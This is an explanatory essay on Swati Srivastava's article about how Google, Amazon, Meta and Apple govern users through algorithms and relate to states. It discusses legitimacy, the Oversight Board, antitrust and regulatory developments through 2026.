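# Swati Srivastava's "Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech"

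## The article and the ideas it builds on

*Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech* is an article by the political scientist Swati Srivastava on the power of four American technology companies she calls "Big Tech": Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta) and Apple. She argues that they govern people through algorithms, that their claim to govern is weak, and that their power has changed how companies and states deal with each other. She writes for scholars of international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies politics across borders. She thinks IR had left the subject too much to other fields.

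Cambridge University Press (2023) published the article online on November 23, 2021, and in print in September 2023, in the journal *Perspectives on Politics* (volume 21, number 3, pages 989 to 1000). The citation year is a little misleading because the facts in the text date from 2021. Facebook had renamed itself Meta only a few weeks before the article appeared online.

Srivastava wrote the article as an assistant professor at Purdue University, where she taught from 2018 to 2026. Since 2026 she has held a joint appointment at the University of Maryland, in government and politics and in its institute for artificial intelligence. Her first book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022), examines how states and private actors produce sovereign power together, with the English East India Company as one of its cases. Her work on technology companies grew out of that book. In a 2024 interview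 with E-International Relations, she recalled asking herself while writing its conclusion, "who is the East India Company of today?"

Perspectives on Politics classes the article as a "reflection." The journal's guidelines for authors, *Preparing your materials*, describe reflections as peer-reviewed academic essays that can propose a research agenda and may omit the research design needed to test a hypothesis. Under these guidelines, empirical claims still need convincing evidence. The editors typically seek three reviews for a reflection and four for a full article, according to Cambridge University Press. Srivastava calls her piece "agenda-setting," which is fair because she collected no data for it and took nearly every figure from someone else's book, report or news story. Readers can judge whether her concepts fit the companies and whether the borrowed facts are accurate, but they can't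 expect the article to settle how far algorithms change what people do, because she did not set out to measure that.

### From behavioral data to automated decisions

An algorithm is a set of computational rules. Srivastava studies classification algorithms, which learn from data to sort people or content into categories and predict behavior. These algorithms start to govern when someone lets their predictions determine decisions. "Algorithmic governance" is the ordering of social life by deferring to automated decisions, whoever runs them, so the term covers a welfare office as well as Facebook. Srivastava takes the core of this definition from Just and Latzer's *Governance by Algorithms* (2016), which describes algorithms as "a source and factor of social order." It also distinguishes governance *by* algorithms from governance *of* algorithms, meaning the regulation of the programs.

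The process runs in a loop. Srivastava draws heavily on *Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017), the report of a workshop in Galway, which lists the stages as collection, processing, use, and feedback. First, a company or agency records behavior, such as what people post, where they go, and whom they know. A program then looks for patterns that have accompanied some outcome in the past, and uses them to place a new person or post in a category, such as likely spammer or poor credit risk. The patterns can be odd. A high rate of declined friend requests may help classify someone as a spammer or extremist, and a lender that works through a phone app may look at how much battery an applicant had left, an example from Srivastava's glossary for the magazine Humanities, *The Algorithms Are Thinking About You Right Now* (2022). The category carries a prediction, often expressed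 as a probability. The system acts on the prediction by showing the post, refusing the loan, or flagging the account, and whatever the person does next is collected as new data.

In an invented example with invented numbers, a social media feed has one place at the top of Ana's screen and two posts to choose from: a knitting pattern from a friend, and an article about the town council election from a page she follows. From millions of past cases, the program has learned to start every post at a score of −3, add 1 if it comes from a friend, and add 1.5 if the user has clicked on the topic before. Ana has clicked on knitting but never on local politics, so the knitting pattern scores −3 + 1 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the election article stays at −3. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score *s* into the probability of a click, which is about 38 percent for the knitting pattern and 5 percent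 for the election article.

So the program puts the knitting post on top. Ana clicks on it and puts the phone away, and the program records one more click on knitting and nothing that could raise the score of local politics. Somebody decided that the feed should rank posts by expected clicks, but nobody at the company decided that Ana should hear less about the council, and nobody wrote the 1 or the 1.5.

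Real feeds weigh far more signals and predict several kinds of reaction, but the principle is the same. When Twitter released its code in March 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, recognized a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Srivastava cites a figure of more than six million predictions per second for Facebook's 2.8 billion users.

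### What is new about it

Rulers have long made populations easier to see and manage, an idea Srivastava credits to the political scientist James Scott. She compares algorithms to cartography, then names two ways in which they differ from the older tools. First, algorithms work faster and on a larger scale, because processors have become cheap and fast and data, unlike oil, isn't used up. Second, programmers used to write out all the rules, but a machine-learning program derives its own, like the 1 and the 1.5 in Ana's feed, by applying a learning procedure to a large body of data.

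Both points come from Danaher and colleagues, who were more cautious about the novelty. They placed algorithmic governance in a long history of mechanized bureaucracy and called the differences from earlier systems "largely a matter of degree and not of type." The change in who writes the rules seems more likely to be new, since it makes the reasons for a decision harder to recover, a worry that had prompted the Galway workshop.

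Srivastava also misuses a term when she compares data with oil. She calls data "nonexcludable" because many parties can share it without loss of quality, but economists call that property nonrivalry. A good is nonexcludable when its owner cannot keep others from using it, and the large companies largely succeed in keeping others from using their data. Just and Latzer saw this exclusive control as a new form of digital inequality, and Srivastava's own argument about concentrated power depends on the data being excludable.

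A second correction is that click prediction is ordinarily supervised, although Srivastava writes that classification algorithms use "unsupervised and semi-supervised" machine learning. In supervised learning, a program trains on examples that already carry the right answer, or label. In unsupervised learning, it groups unlabelled cases by resemblance, and semi-supervised learning mixes a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Her glossary in Humanities explains the first two correctly, using a program that learns to read handwriting either from labelled images or by clustering similar ones. Click prediction fits her description of supervised learning because each time the feed shows Ana a post, whether she clicks is the label. Unsupervised methods have other uses, such as finding groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but they don't rank a typical feed.

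The correction leaves Srivastava's point about opacity intact. Srivastava later cites unsupervised learning to explain why even designers cannot say how a system reached its output, but a large neural network trained on labelled clicks is also hard to interpret. The correction matters more for responsibility, because labels exist only when somebody has chosen what to predict. Companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits, as the Knight First Amendment Institute has explained, because these measure the attention that they can sell to advertisers. The company therefore sets the goal, and it can answer for that goal even though the program finds its own rules and engineers may be unable to explain a particular ranking.

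Srivastava also distinguishes algorithms that authorities use from algorithms *as* authorities. A tax office that lets a program pick out suspicious returns is using an algorithm to exercise power it already had. When algorithms are themselves authorities, people defer to the output, as when an employer trusts a score over an impression from an interview, or a user of a dating service accepts that the match is a good one. Just and Latzer similarly separated algorithms as instruments of power from algorithms as increasingly autonomous actors. The distinction is suggestive, but Srivastava does not do much with it here. For most of the article, the companies are the authorities and the algorithms are their means. She returned to the idea of algorithms as authorities in the interview with E-International Relations, where she found the growing acceptance of AI in daily life a more interesting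 political question than bias alone.

### Surveillance and discrimination

The article's account of the harms summarizes earlier scholarship and reporting. It begins with surveillance. The programs learn from data, and more data, and more varied data, tends to improve their predictions, so a company always has a reason to collect more. Amnesty International reported in 2019 that an idle Android phone had sent Google 900 data points in 24 hours. Facebook's Like and Share buttons track visitors on more than 10 million websites, whether or not the visitor has an account. In the article, Srivastava puts the buttons on two-thirds of the thousand most-visited sites, but in the Humanities glossary a few months later, the figure is "more than one third." The tracking is not in doubt, but the two-thirds figure needs checking before anyone repeats it.

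Another concern is bias. Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and media, found that Google returned more negative images, some of them pornographic, for Black women and girls than for white women and girls. To show discrimination in a decision about a person's prospects, Srivastava draws on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's account of an Amazon hiring tool. The tool, trained on ten years of men's resumes, marked applicants down for having attended a women's college or for phrases such as "women's chess club." It learned to discriminate from the past decisions in its data, so no programmer needed to write a rule against women. The case is weaker evidence about Big Tech's rule over the public, since Amazon was acting as an employer and the people it harmed were job applicants.

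The law gives some protection against bias by race or gender. Srivastava cites the legal scholar Orla Lynskey, who warns that algorithms can also sort people by traits the law does not protect, especially poverty, and so steer them toward predatory loans or higher prices.

### Private authority and legitimacy

The ideas so far don't require a specialist in international relations, but according to Srivastava, the field offers work on rulers who are not states.

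Srivastava draws on research about private authority, which is rule-making by actors other than states that others follow. Scholars define the term differently. A broad usage, which Srivastava attributes to Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter (1999) among others, includes setting agendas and spreading norms as well as writing rules. Jessica Green (2014) reserved the term for actors who make rules or set standards "that others in world politics adopt." Srivastava reports both usages without choosing between them, although the choice affects which of the companies' practices count as private authority. Google's search ranking qualifies under the broad usage because it shapes what people find out. It fits Green's definition less well, since it is a stretch to say that a person who reads the first result has adopted a rule or standard. Facebook's written rules about posts fit her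 definition much better because users accept them as a condition of having an account.

Green also distinguished between delegated and entrepreneurial private authority. A state hands over delegated authority, as when a government hires a company to do part of its policing. An actor builds entrepreneurial authority for itself by working out a way to govern and then persuading others to go along. Srivastava's examples of the entrepreneurial kind are the International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards and promotes them to firms and governments, and Amnesty International, which campaigns for human rights. If challenged, a contractor can point to the government that hired it, but an entrepreneurial authority must win acceptance from the people it proposes to govern.

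A private actor must win legitimacy. Srivastava adopts Ian Hurd's (1999) definition of legitimacy as the belief among the governed that a rule or institution "ought to be obeyed." People who comply out of fear or self-interest do not make a rule legitimate in this sense. Cutler, Haufler and Porter wrote that a private actor's expertise, a history of exercising authority that people have come to accept, or a grant of power from a state can support this belief. Beliefs are hard to observe, so researchers look for outward signs, such as whether governments, companies and peers defer to the actor. Srivastava also writes of "consent," which a user can give without holding this belief, for example by clicking "I agree" on a page of terms.

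### How the article is built

After discussing algorithms and their harms, Srivastava examines two arenas. The first is Big Tech companies' rule over users, which she treats as entrepreneurial authority. She examines herding (steering users by arranging what they see and which actions are easy) and content moderation, and finds that the companies fall short on legitimacy. The second arena is the companies' relations with states, which she sorts into three kinds: interdependence, where states rely on Big Tech; circumvention, where Big Tech resists states; and curtailment, where states restrain Big Tech. A short conclusion lists topics for further research.

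Srivastava treats herding and content moderation as prominent examples of algorithmic power and does not claim that they cover all the ways a platform can rule. After surveying more than 80 internet services, Just and Latzer had sorted such services into nine types by what they do, including search, filtering, scoring and recommendation. Srivastava quotes their paper but does not adopt their scheme or offer a formal typology of algorithmic power of her own. A taxonomy of that power appeared only in later work.

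## How Big Tech governs its users, and why Srivastava doubts its right to

Srivastava first looks at how the companies rule the people who use their products. She calls their authority entrepreneurial because no state gave it to them. Content moderation resembles government in the ordinary sense because it has written rules and penalties. Herding has neither, and whether it counts as rule depends on how much it changes what people do.

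### Herding

The idea comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book on surveillance capitalism. Zuboff wrote that a company that controls key elements of a person's surroundings can, from a distance, make some actions more likely and close off others. Srivastava's main example is Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts by author, popularity, type and time of posting, and mixes in advertisements. Users can always scroll down or search for something else, but Facebook steers them by choosing what appears first.

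Her best evidence is a study of archived Facebook profiles by Kjerstin Thorson and colleagues (2019), who examined how the platform categorizes its users' political interest. People saw political posts only partly because they were interested in politics. The algorithm also classed them as politically interested based on their own and their friends' behavior on the site, and this led to them seeing political content. Ana, whose feed stopped showing her news of the town council, is the reverse case. Thorson and colleagues warned that Facebook won't necessarily show people like her the posts that might revive their interest. The study is good evidence that categories affect what people see, but it does not establish that people who saw less politics went on to think or vote differently.

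Outsiders can exploit the feed too. Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian firm with links to the Kremlin, created 470 pages and profiles and 3,000 advertisements, which reached more than 126 million Americans. About 62,000 people, roughly one in 2,000 of those reached, pledged to attend one of 129 rallies and other events. The number of pledges is the relevant figure for a claim about steering behavior, though some people who pledged may not have attended.

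The Trending Topics episode shows Facebook changing how it steers users to news. Facebook introduced this list of popular stories in 2014, using algorithms to detect what was spreading and contract journalists to oversee the result. In 2016, after conservatives accused it of suppressing right-wing stories, Facebook dismissed the journalists and left the list to the algorithms. By August the list was promoting stories regardless of their reliability. Three days before the election, BuzzFeed reported that 140 pro-Trump fake news sites, all registered in Macedonia, were drawing more engagement on Facebook than mainstream outlets. Srivastava doesn't separate these events, but users also shared such stories with each other, so we can't tell from the Macedonian figures how much the unsupervised list contributed. The episode is better evidence of who decides, since a handful of executives, under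 pressure from one political side, changed how news reached a very large public.

News publishers also adapt to the algorithm by writing headlines that it will rank highly. Srivastava counts the resulting clickbait and the sheer volume of material as "information pollution," even when the stories are true.

### Content moderation

Facebook took 18 months to make its first permanent hire for content moderation. It eventually wrote a short list of standards, which, according to the journalist Steven Levy, went along the lines of "Like, Hitler? We're against it. Pants, you need to wear them." By the time Srivastava wrote the paper, the standards had grown to more than 10,000 words.

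The legal scholar Kate Klonick attributes similar growth at YouTube to a sharp rise in uploads, users from more countries, and larger teams of moderators with different backgrounds. A few colleagues in one office can work from a vague standard because they share a sense of what it means, but a large, scattered workforce needs it spelled out. Facebook also came under pressure from women and racial minorities, who argued that harassment had become so bad that platforms had a duty to step in. Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, counts 27 sections in Meta's current Community Standards and notes that the company published no details of its internal enforcement until April 2018, so for years users could not read the working version of the rules that governed them.

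Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, called the company "more like a government than a traditional company" because it sets policies for a large community.

### Neither "an authority" nor "in authority"

Srivastava uses a distinction from Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong (2017) to ask whether the companies have a right to govern. A doctor is *an* authority, because patients follow the advice of someone who knows more than they do. Players accept a referee's call because of the referee's position, even if they had a better view, so the referee is *in* authority.

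Srivastava argues that Big Tech companies are neither experts in governing nor holders of an office. Facebook is not an expert on regulating speech, especially across all the countries where it operates, and Zuckerberg has conceded that building products is "quite different from the work of governing a community." Nobody asked the companies to govern, and users who don't consent cannot easily get rid of them.

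The claim that the companies lack expertise needs narrowing, because a few paragraphs later Srivastava worries about their "monopolistic expertise." Both can be true if the expertise is of different kinds. Google's engineers know better than anyone how to remove a page from search results, but this gives them no special insight into which pages should be removed. Companies can also get help from outside. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes platforms bringing in experts to lend weight to decisions about content, with Facebook's Oversight Board as the best-known example. It also treats a platform's standing as dependent on local conditions. That standing is strong in Myanmar, where Facebook users had few other sources of information, and weak in China, where the state decides.

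The objection that nobody asked Big Tech to govern is weaker than it sounds, since nobody asked Amnesty International or the International Organization for Standardization either. An entrepreneurial authority appoints itself by definition, so self-appointment can't distinguish Facebook from the cases Srivastava treats as normal. The difficulty of leaving is a stronger reason for doubt. Facebook users who close their accounts lose touch with people who are still there, and the company also tracks people who never joined. Changing search engines, however, takes a few seconds. The article treats the four companies together here, though some are much harder to leave than others.

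### Why clear rules would not be enough

Srivastava thinks algorithms would get in the way of a company's legitimacy even if it published clear rules and gave every user a fair hearing. One reason is that people often can't tell when an algorithm is affecting them. In her example from government, welfare claimants had little idea how an automated system had cut their benefits. People who don't know they are being ruled can't come to believe that the rule deserves obedience. This objection applies most strongly to herding, because nobody is notified when a post fails to reach the top of the feed, whereas a user whose post disappears at least has something to complain about.

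Even a program's designers have difficulty explaining it once it has been trained. This also undermines the human rights checks that reformers want companies to carry out, because a company can't assess the risks of a system it doesn't understand.

The remaining worry is political, because companies can claim that only they can police these systems if outsiders cannot understand them. In the 2014 Google Spain case, the European Court of Justice ruled that people could require Google to remove certain links from searches on their names, the so-called right to be forgotten. Only Google could carry this out, so it became the first judge of every request. According to the legal scholar Julia Powles, it then shaped the public debate by presenting itself as a "truth engine." The case supports Srivastava only in part, because someone whom Google turns down can go to a data-protection authority or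 a court, which can review a single refusal without understanding the whole ranking system.

### Belief, consent and coercion

Srivastava's evidence doesn't quite match her definition of legitimacy. The definition, which she takes from Hurd, concerns what the governed believe, while "no one asked" is a claim about consent. A user who never agreed to anything may still think that Facebook's ban on threats deserves obedience. Srivastava shifts between belief and consent without measuring either.

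Chu, relying largely on surveys of Americans that the Knight Foundation published in 2020, writes that people do not trust platforms to make the right decisions about content. Srivastava would expect such distrust, but the surveys are old and cover only one country. Trust is also not quite what Hurd meant, since people can doubt a court's judgment and still think its rulings bind them. A closer test would be to ask users whether they would follow a platform rule they disliked if they could break it unnoticed.

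Srivastava ends this part of the article by asking whether Big Tech's rule could ever count as legitimate authority, or is closer to coercion. She quotes Hurd's definition of coercion, which refers to "asymmetrical physical power." Big Tech's rule is plainly not coercion by that definition, since a news feed uses no physical power. Her question also leaves out self-interest, which is probably why many users put up with the rules, since their friends or customers are there.

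In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a way to avoid choosing between authority and coercion. He defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing a community's norms. Threats are one way to do this, and another is to make breaking a norm impossible. In Meta's virtual world, for example, a personal boundary stops one user's avatar from groping another's, so users have no choice about whether to comply. Lazar extends this to an imaginary city, "Pre-Emptopolis," where software makes every forbidden act impossible. The city needs neither law nor punishment, but its residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide. On this view, authority is the right to govern, whatever the means, so a ruler who never coerces anyone may still lack it.

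Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Good results and fair procedures don't settle who may use it, because the right to govern has to come from the community through democratic procedures. The objection that "nobody asked" therefore matters under his standard, but not under Hurd's definition. Users' belief that a platform is legitimate would not be enough for Lazar, and the lack of that belief would not be the main problem. He does not call for an end to algorithmic power, since platforms need some of it to protect users from each other. His standard is hard to apply to Facebook, whose users live under many governments, because it is unclear which community would have to authorize the company's power.

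### Remedies

Srivastava considers several ways to hold the companies responsible. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call on companies to check their effects on human rights and provide remedies, but do not specify how much of either is enough. The UN framework also treats corporations as "specialized economic organs" whose duties should not simply mirror those of states, a view that fits poorly with companies that make rules for billions of people.

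Two proposals come from American law. One would treat the platforms like public utilities, with duties to provide access and not to discriminate. This seems easier to apply to cloud storage than to a feed, which is designed to favor some posts over others. The other would extend the state-action doctrine, under which a private party doing the government's work can be held liable for constitutional violations, as private physicians in prisons already can. It could apply to a company that runs a welfare algorithm for a state, but probably not to a News Feed that no government ordered.

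Others want the companies to regulate themselves better. The legal scholar Jack Balkin lists what users might expect: fair and transparent procedures, reasons for decisions, a way to complain and demand reform, and some part in governing, however limited. Only the last begins to meet Lazar's demand. Srivastava does not choose among the remedies and leaves it to IR scholars to work out what international responsibility should mean for such companies. She examines one attempt at self-regulation in detail.

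### The Oversight Board

Facebook's Oversight Board began work in October 2020, with a former Danish prime minister and a Nobel laureate among its members. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, traces the board's origins to public anger in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech in Myanmar. Users can appeal to the board once they have exhausted the company's own process, and the company can also refer cases.

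Srivastava found the Oversight Board's mandate narrow. For the first seven months, users could appeal only removals, not posts that Facebook had left up, and they could not challenge advertising or algorithms. The Board therefore dealt only with moderation, not herding. About 200,000 posts a day were eligible for appeal, and the Board had issued 18 decisions. Compared with a full year of eligible posts, that would be roughly one decision for every four million.

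The Oversight Board's most prominent case was Donald Trump's. Facebook suspended him on January 7, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and referred the case to the Board two weeks later, by which time he had left office. Under the bylaws he could not appeal the suspension himself. In May the Board upheld it but objected that Facebook had set no time limit: "Facebook cannot make up the rules as it goes." The Board insisted on a rule but let Facebook write it, and Facebook settled on a two-year suspension.

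By the time Srivastava returned to the subject in *Meta's Mandate-Free Governance* (New America, 2023), the Oversight Board had issued 35 case decisions and two policy opinions. Her earlier article had presented the Board as self-regulation, but she now saw it as part of an expansion of private rule. Facebook governs other people without an explicit mandate, which she calls "private polity-making," whereas an ordinary corporate code governs a company's own conduct and a military contractor acts for a state. She still preferred the Board to Twitter's approach. Elon Musk promised a moderation council there in October 2022, then reinstated Trump after a user poll without waiting for the council.

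The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024) makes the most searching criticism in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. Early critics had called the Board a "folly" and "toothless." Within a few years, major newspapers were reporting its decisions much like court rulings, the American Civil Liberties Union was submitting comments, and Israel's Supreme Court had cited it as an example of due process. The Board had done rather well at winning deference from institutions, though this is little evidence of how ordinary users saw it.

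Douek doubts that the acceptance is worth much. She credits the Board with real independence and with reforms that activists had long sought without success. But she argues that it has not explained what view of free speech guides it and has often avoided a definite answer in the hardest cases. She also objects that it counts the recommendations Meta adopts without finding out whether they improve anything for users. The counts themselves vary. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, with about 75 percent implemented, while the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), its regularly updated home page, reports more than 250, with 60 percent implemented or in progress. Douek's criticism also raises a problem for Srivastava's approach, because a governor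 may win legitimacy without governing any better.

The Board's limits became clearer in January 2025, when Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking program in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The company says it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

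Later that year Meta did ask the Oversight Board which countries to leave out if it took the program abroad. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board saw possible benefits for free expression but warned against expansion under repressive governments, in conflicts and around some elections. A writer for Just Security cited the opinion as evidence that the Board can be a meaningful check on platform power. The Board can be such a check when Meta consults it, but Meta had already made the larger decision alone, much as Facebook had with Trending Topics.

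On October 20, 2026, Meta's Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterms and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The board's co-chairs replied that Meta's safeguards should have caught the "No Kings" error, and that the company still publishes no measures of how well its election enforcement works.

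Meta has legally committed to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts, as the newspaper Dawn reported in December 2025, but it can disregard the Board's broader recommendations. Douek argues that even the decisions on posts have force only as long as Meta agrees.

The Board's funding raises the same difficulty. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's budget, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money secures operations through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back, though the company can decline to add more. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was a break with Meta, after which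 the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

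## How Big Tech and states depend on, resist and restrain each other

The Oversight Board's power depends on Meta's cooperation, so anyone who wants to force the company to act needs a state. But states are awkward regulators of Big Tech because they also use its data and software. Srivastava rejects the older picture of states on one side and markets on the other. Her three relations allow for both cooperation and conflict.

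### Interdependence

Governments that want to remove posts, watch suspects or solve burglaries often lack the data and staff, while Big Tech companies have already built systems that collect and sort data. Srivastava says less about what the companies gain. Their gains include contracts and goodwill, and Amnesty International has warned that access to their data gives governments "a powerful disincentive" to regulate corporate surveillance.

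States come close to delegating authority to Big Tech when they use it for censorship. A state that orders Facebook to remove illegal posts leaves Facebook to work out which posts are illegal, and only automated classification can handle the volume. Srivastava adds that Facebook has helped Pakistan identify blasphemy and helped Russia block pages supporting Vladimir Putin's critics, and that Apple keeps Chinese users' data on servers in China, where the company can't stop the state from reading it.

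Her main example of surveillance comes from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. Srivastava writes that he revealed that Facebook and Google "were sharing user data" with American, British and allied intelligence agencies. "Sharing" is too loose a word, because the NSA used legal orders to obtain data from the companies through the Prism program. The documents also described American and British agencies copying traffic from the cables between Google's data centers, apparently without Google's knowledge. Google responded by encrypting those links, which looks more like resistance than dependence.

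Police use of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras is a better example. Srivastava reports more than 2,000 partnerships allowing US law enforcement agencies to use Ring's data, but their access was less direct than this suggests. Agencies that joined Ring's Neighbors app could ask camera owners for footage, and the owners could refuse. Ring first sent these requests as private messages and later required police to post them publicly, as ITPro's *Amazon’s Ring now requires police to request doorbell videos publicly* describes. Ring has also handed over footage without the owner's consent in situations it judged to be emergencies.

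The arrangement keeps changing. Ring ended the request feature in early 2024. Just over a year later, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025), it announced a partnership with Axon, a police technology company, that would bring requests back. In August 2026, Ring announced an encryption system that limits what it can give police. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) explains that each camera's footage gets a new key every five minutes, and that Ring deletes its copies after 24 hours while the owner's devices keep theirs. Police with a warrant can still get subscriber details and encrypted files from Ring, and they can still ask the owner for the video. Amazon planned to phase the system in from September and then make it the default worldwide.

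Ring keeps the keys for 24 hours because its cloud algorithms for alerts and video search work only on readable footage. Owners who choose full end-to-end encryption lose those features. The software that makes the doorbell more useful than a plain camera therefore gives Ring a reason to hold keys that police might want.

### Circumvention

Circumvention is when companies resist what they see as state overreach, usually on grounds of human rights or ethics. The state wants something the company is best placed to supply, but the company wants to keep the trust of its customers or staff. The label doesn't fit the two best-known examples well, because Apple and Google refused openly instead of finding a way around the state.

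After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used. The FBI could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would endanger other iPhones. The government dropped the case six weeks later, after an outside firm got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

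In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users rather than build a way in. The US government sided with Apple and announced in August that Britain had backed down, but that autumn the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a narrower order.

Srivastava mentions the San Bernardino case only in passing. It gives little support to an argument about algorithmic governance, because the dispute was about encryption and did not involve decisions made by a classification algorithm.

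Google's work for the Pentagon does involve such algorithms. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used image recognition to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and within a week it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." Srivastava writes that Google terminated the contract and issued the principles after Amazon had taken over the work, but Google let the contract expire and had issued the principles before Amazon took over.

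Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The Pentagon gave Google one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July, and in December launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

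Srivastava describes this kind of ethics as coming from employees. That was right for 2018, but the employees' leverage did not last. In 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nobody outside Google could enforce the pledge either.

### Curtailment

Big Tech needs access to markets that states control, so states can set conditions on privacy, speech and competition. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing." Srivastava notes its broad exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

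She doesn't quote the larger limit that follows, which restricts the right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan qualifies, but leaving the council election article out of Ana's feed almost certainly does not, so Article 22 hardly restricts herding. It does restrict scoring to some extent. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the agency can't escape the rule just because a bank employee makes the final decision.

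The EU's Digital Services Act was still a proposal when Srivastava wrote, and she expected it to add liability for content moderation and force companies to disclose their algorithms. The law that the EU adopted in 2022 largely kept the old rule that a platform is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about. But it requires platforms to give reasons for removals and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, so users in the EU can switch off ranking based on their clicks. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, which isn't one of Srivastava's four companies.

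Srivastava attributes Big Tech's protection from speech regulation in the United States to Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, but that law mainly stops people from suing a platform over what its users post. The Constitution is probably the greater obstacle to regulation, since a Supreme Court majority reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's curation of posts can be protected expression. That reasoning can also work against the companies. An appeals court soon concluded that Section 230 doesn't shield TikTok's recommendations if they are TikTok's own speech, though another took the opposite view of Facebook's recommendations in 2025. Srivastava was right that the immunity was under threat, and the legal dispute has shifted toward platforms' algorithms.

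Antitrust law has produced the largest cases. Srivastava says the Justice Department sued both Google and Facebook, but a separate agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought the Facebook case. The FTC announced that suit in December 2020, after an investigation with 48 state attorneys general (FTC 2020). Srivastava also describes Apple and Amazon as under investigation. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 and the Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, so the federal government has now sued all four companies over competition.

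Google has lost two US antitrust cases without being broken up. One federal judge found in 2024 that its search engine was an illegal monopoly, but a year later refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. Another found in 2025 that it had monopolized advertising technology, but in September 2026 she refused to make it sell its ad exchange. The Justice Department had warned her that if Google kept the exchange, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect," as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports. The department was using the opacity that worries Srivastava as an argument for a breakup, since a regulator who can't see what an algorithm does will struggle to enforce rules about it.

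The judge, Leonie Brinkema, chose such rules anyway. Google must connect its tools to rival exchanges on the same terms as its own, under a court-appointed monitor (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The order lasts six years, though the government asked for fifteen. The search case is on appeal. According to MLex (2026), the government wants the lower court to reconsider banning Google's payments to companies that distribute its search engine. Both sides asked to argue the appeal as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

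Meta defeated the FTC's monopoly case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved a monopoly in "personal social networking" because Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. Meta's algorithm helped the company by filling its feeds with recommended content from strangers, which made it resemble those rivals. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October 2026.

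State governments got further with a different approach, a 2023 lawsuit that accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and misleading the public about the risks. On August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing. The California announcement said the deal needed court approval, and China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported two days later that a federal judge had approved it.

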